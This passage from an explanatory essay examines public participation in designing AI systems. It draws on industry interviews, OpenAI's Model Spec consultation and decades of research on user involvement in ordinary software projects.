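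The interviewees gave several reasons. Participation costs a lot, and its value is hard to quantify. It was often unclear who was responsible for it, so teams rarely learned from each other's experience. Some interviewees worried about exploiting participants, and companies saw little benefit in publishing what they had learned. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

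Teams working on a specific product also found it easier to get useful comments, because people could picture themselves using it. One general discussion of AI's possible benefits and harms lacked focus, and the company didn't find it useful. OpenAI avoids some of this difficulty by showing people specific answers instead of the whole Model Spec.

Twelve interviews can't establish how common participation is across an industry, and some employees may have been unable to discuss what their companies were doing. The interviews also took place between September 2022 and January 2023, before Anthropic and OpenAI published experiments showing that large companies can consult a thousand people at a time. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI is still investing in such methods. In its 2025 project, however, OpenAI decided which of the public's preferences to adopt, so the interviews' finding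 about power has held up better than their finding about how little consultation takes place.

More recent evidence doesn't settle how common participation is either, since Mushkani's 2026 collection covers only projects that passed its test of influence.

### What decades of ordinary software projects suggest

Researchers who study business software have asked since the 1970s whether projects go better when users take part. Results differ between individual studies. *A New Look at the Relationship between User Involvement in Systems Development* reviewed 28 of them and concluded that involvement is important to a system's success. He and King combined many more studies and found only a minimal to moderate benefit.

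By a common convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small and one of 0.3 is moderate. In a hypothetical set of 200 software projects, half have a lot of user participation, half have little, and 100 of the 200 succeed. With a correlation of 0.1, 55 of the high-participation projects would succeed, compared with 45 of the others. With 0.3, the figures would be 65 and 35. If "minimal to moderate" means roughly this range, participation is worth having but far from a guarantee of success.

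Even these differences may overstate what participation achieves. A well-run company with a generous budget is more likely to involve users, but it would also be more likely to finish a good system even without them. When the same employees report both how much they took part and how satisfied they are, those who like the system may remember having more say in it. This could be one reason He and King found a stronger effect on attitudes than on productivity. The payroll-screen experiment avoided both problems by varying how much say people had, and it still found a benefit, though only for one small task.

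The findings probably carry over best to the earliest stage of a machine-learning project, when a team decides what the system should do and how it will fit into people's work. For example, a hospital that buys a model to predict which patients will deteriorate has to know when nurses could act on a warning, much as it would with an ordinary alarm. The nurses' advice on this is useful whatever method produces the prediction.

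Findings from studies of ordinary software apply less well to training. When an accountant asks for a payroll screen that rejects negative hours, a programmer can write and test that rule. But if the public wants a chatbot to be objective, developers have to turn that request into training data and hope that the model generalizes as intended. Studies of ordinary software also don't cover the risk that a model will overfit to users' corrections.

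The number of users also differs. In a company with 50 accountants, the five who help design the payroll system know the other 45 and will hear their complaints, but the thousand people who answered OpenAI's questions don't know the chatbot's other users and have no way of hearing from them. Participants' greater satisfaction, the best-supported benefit in the older research, may therefore have little effect on everyone else.
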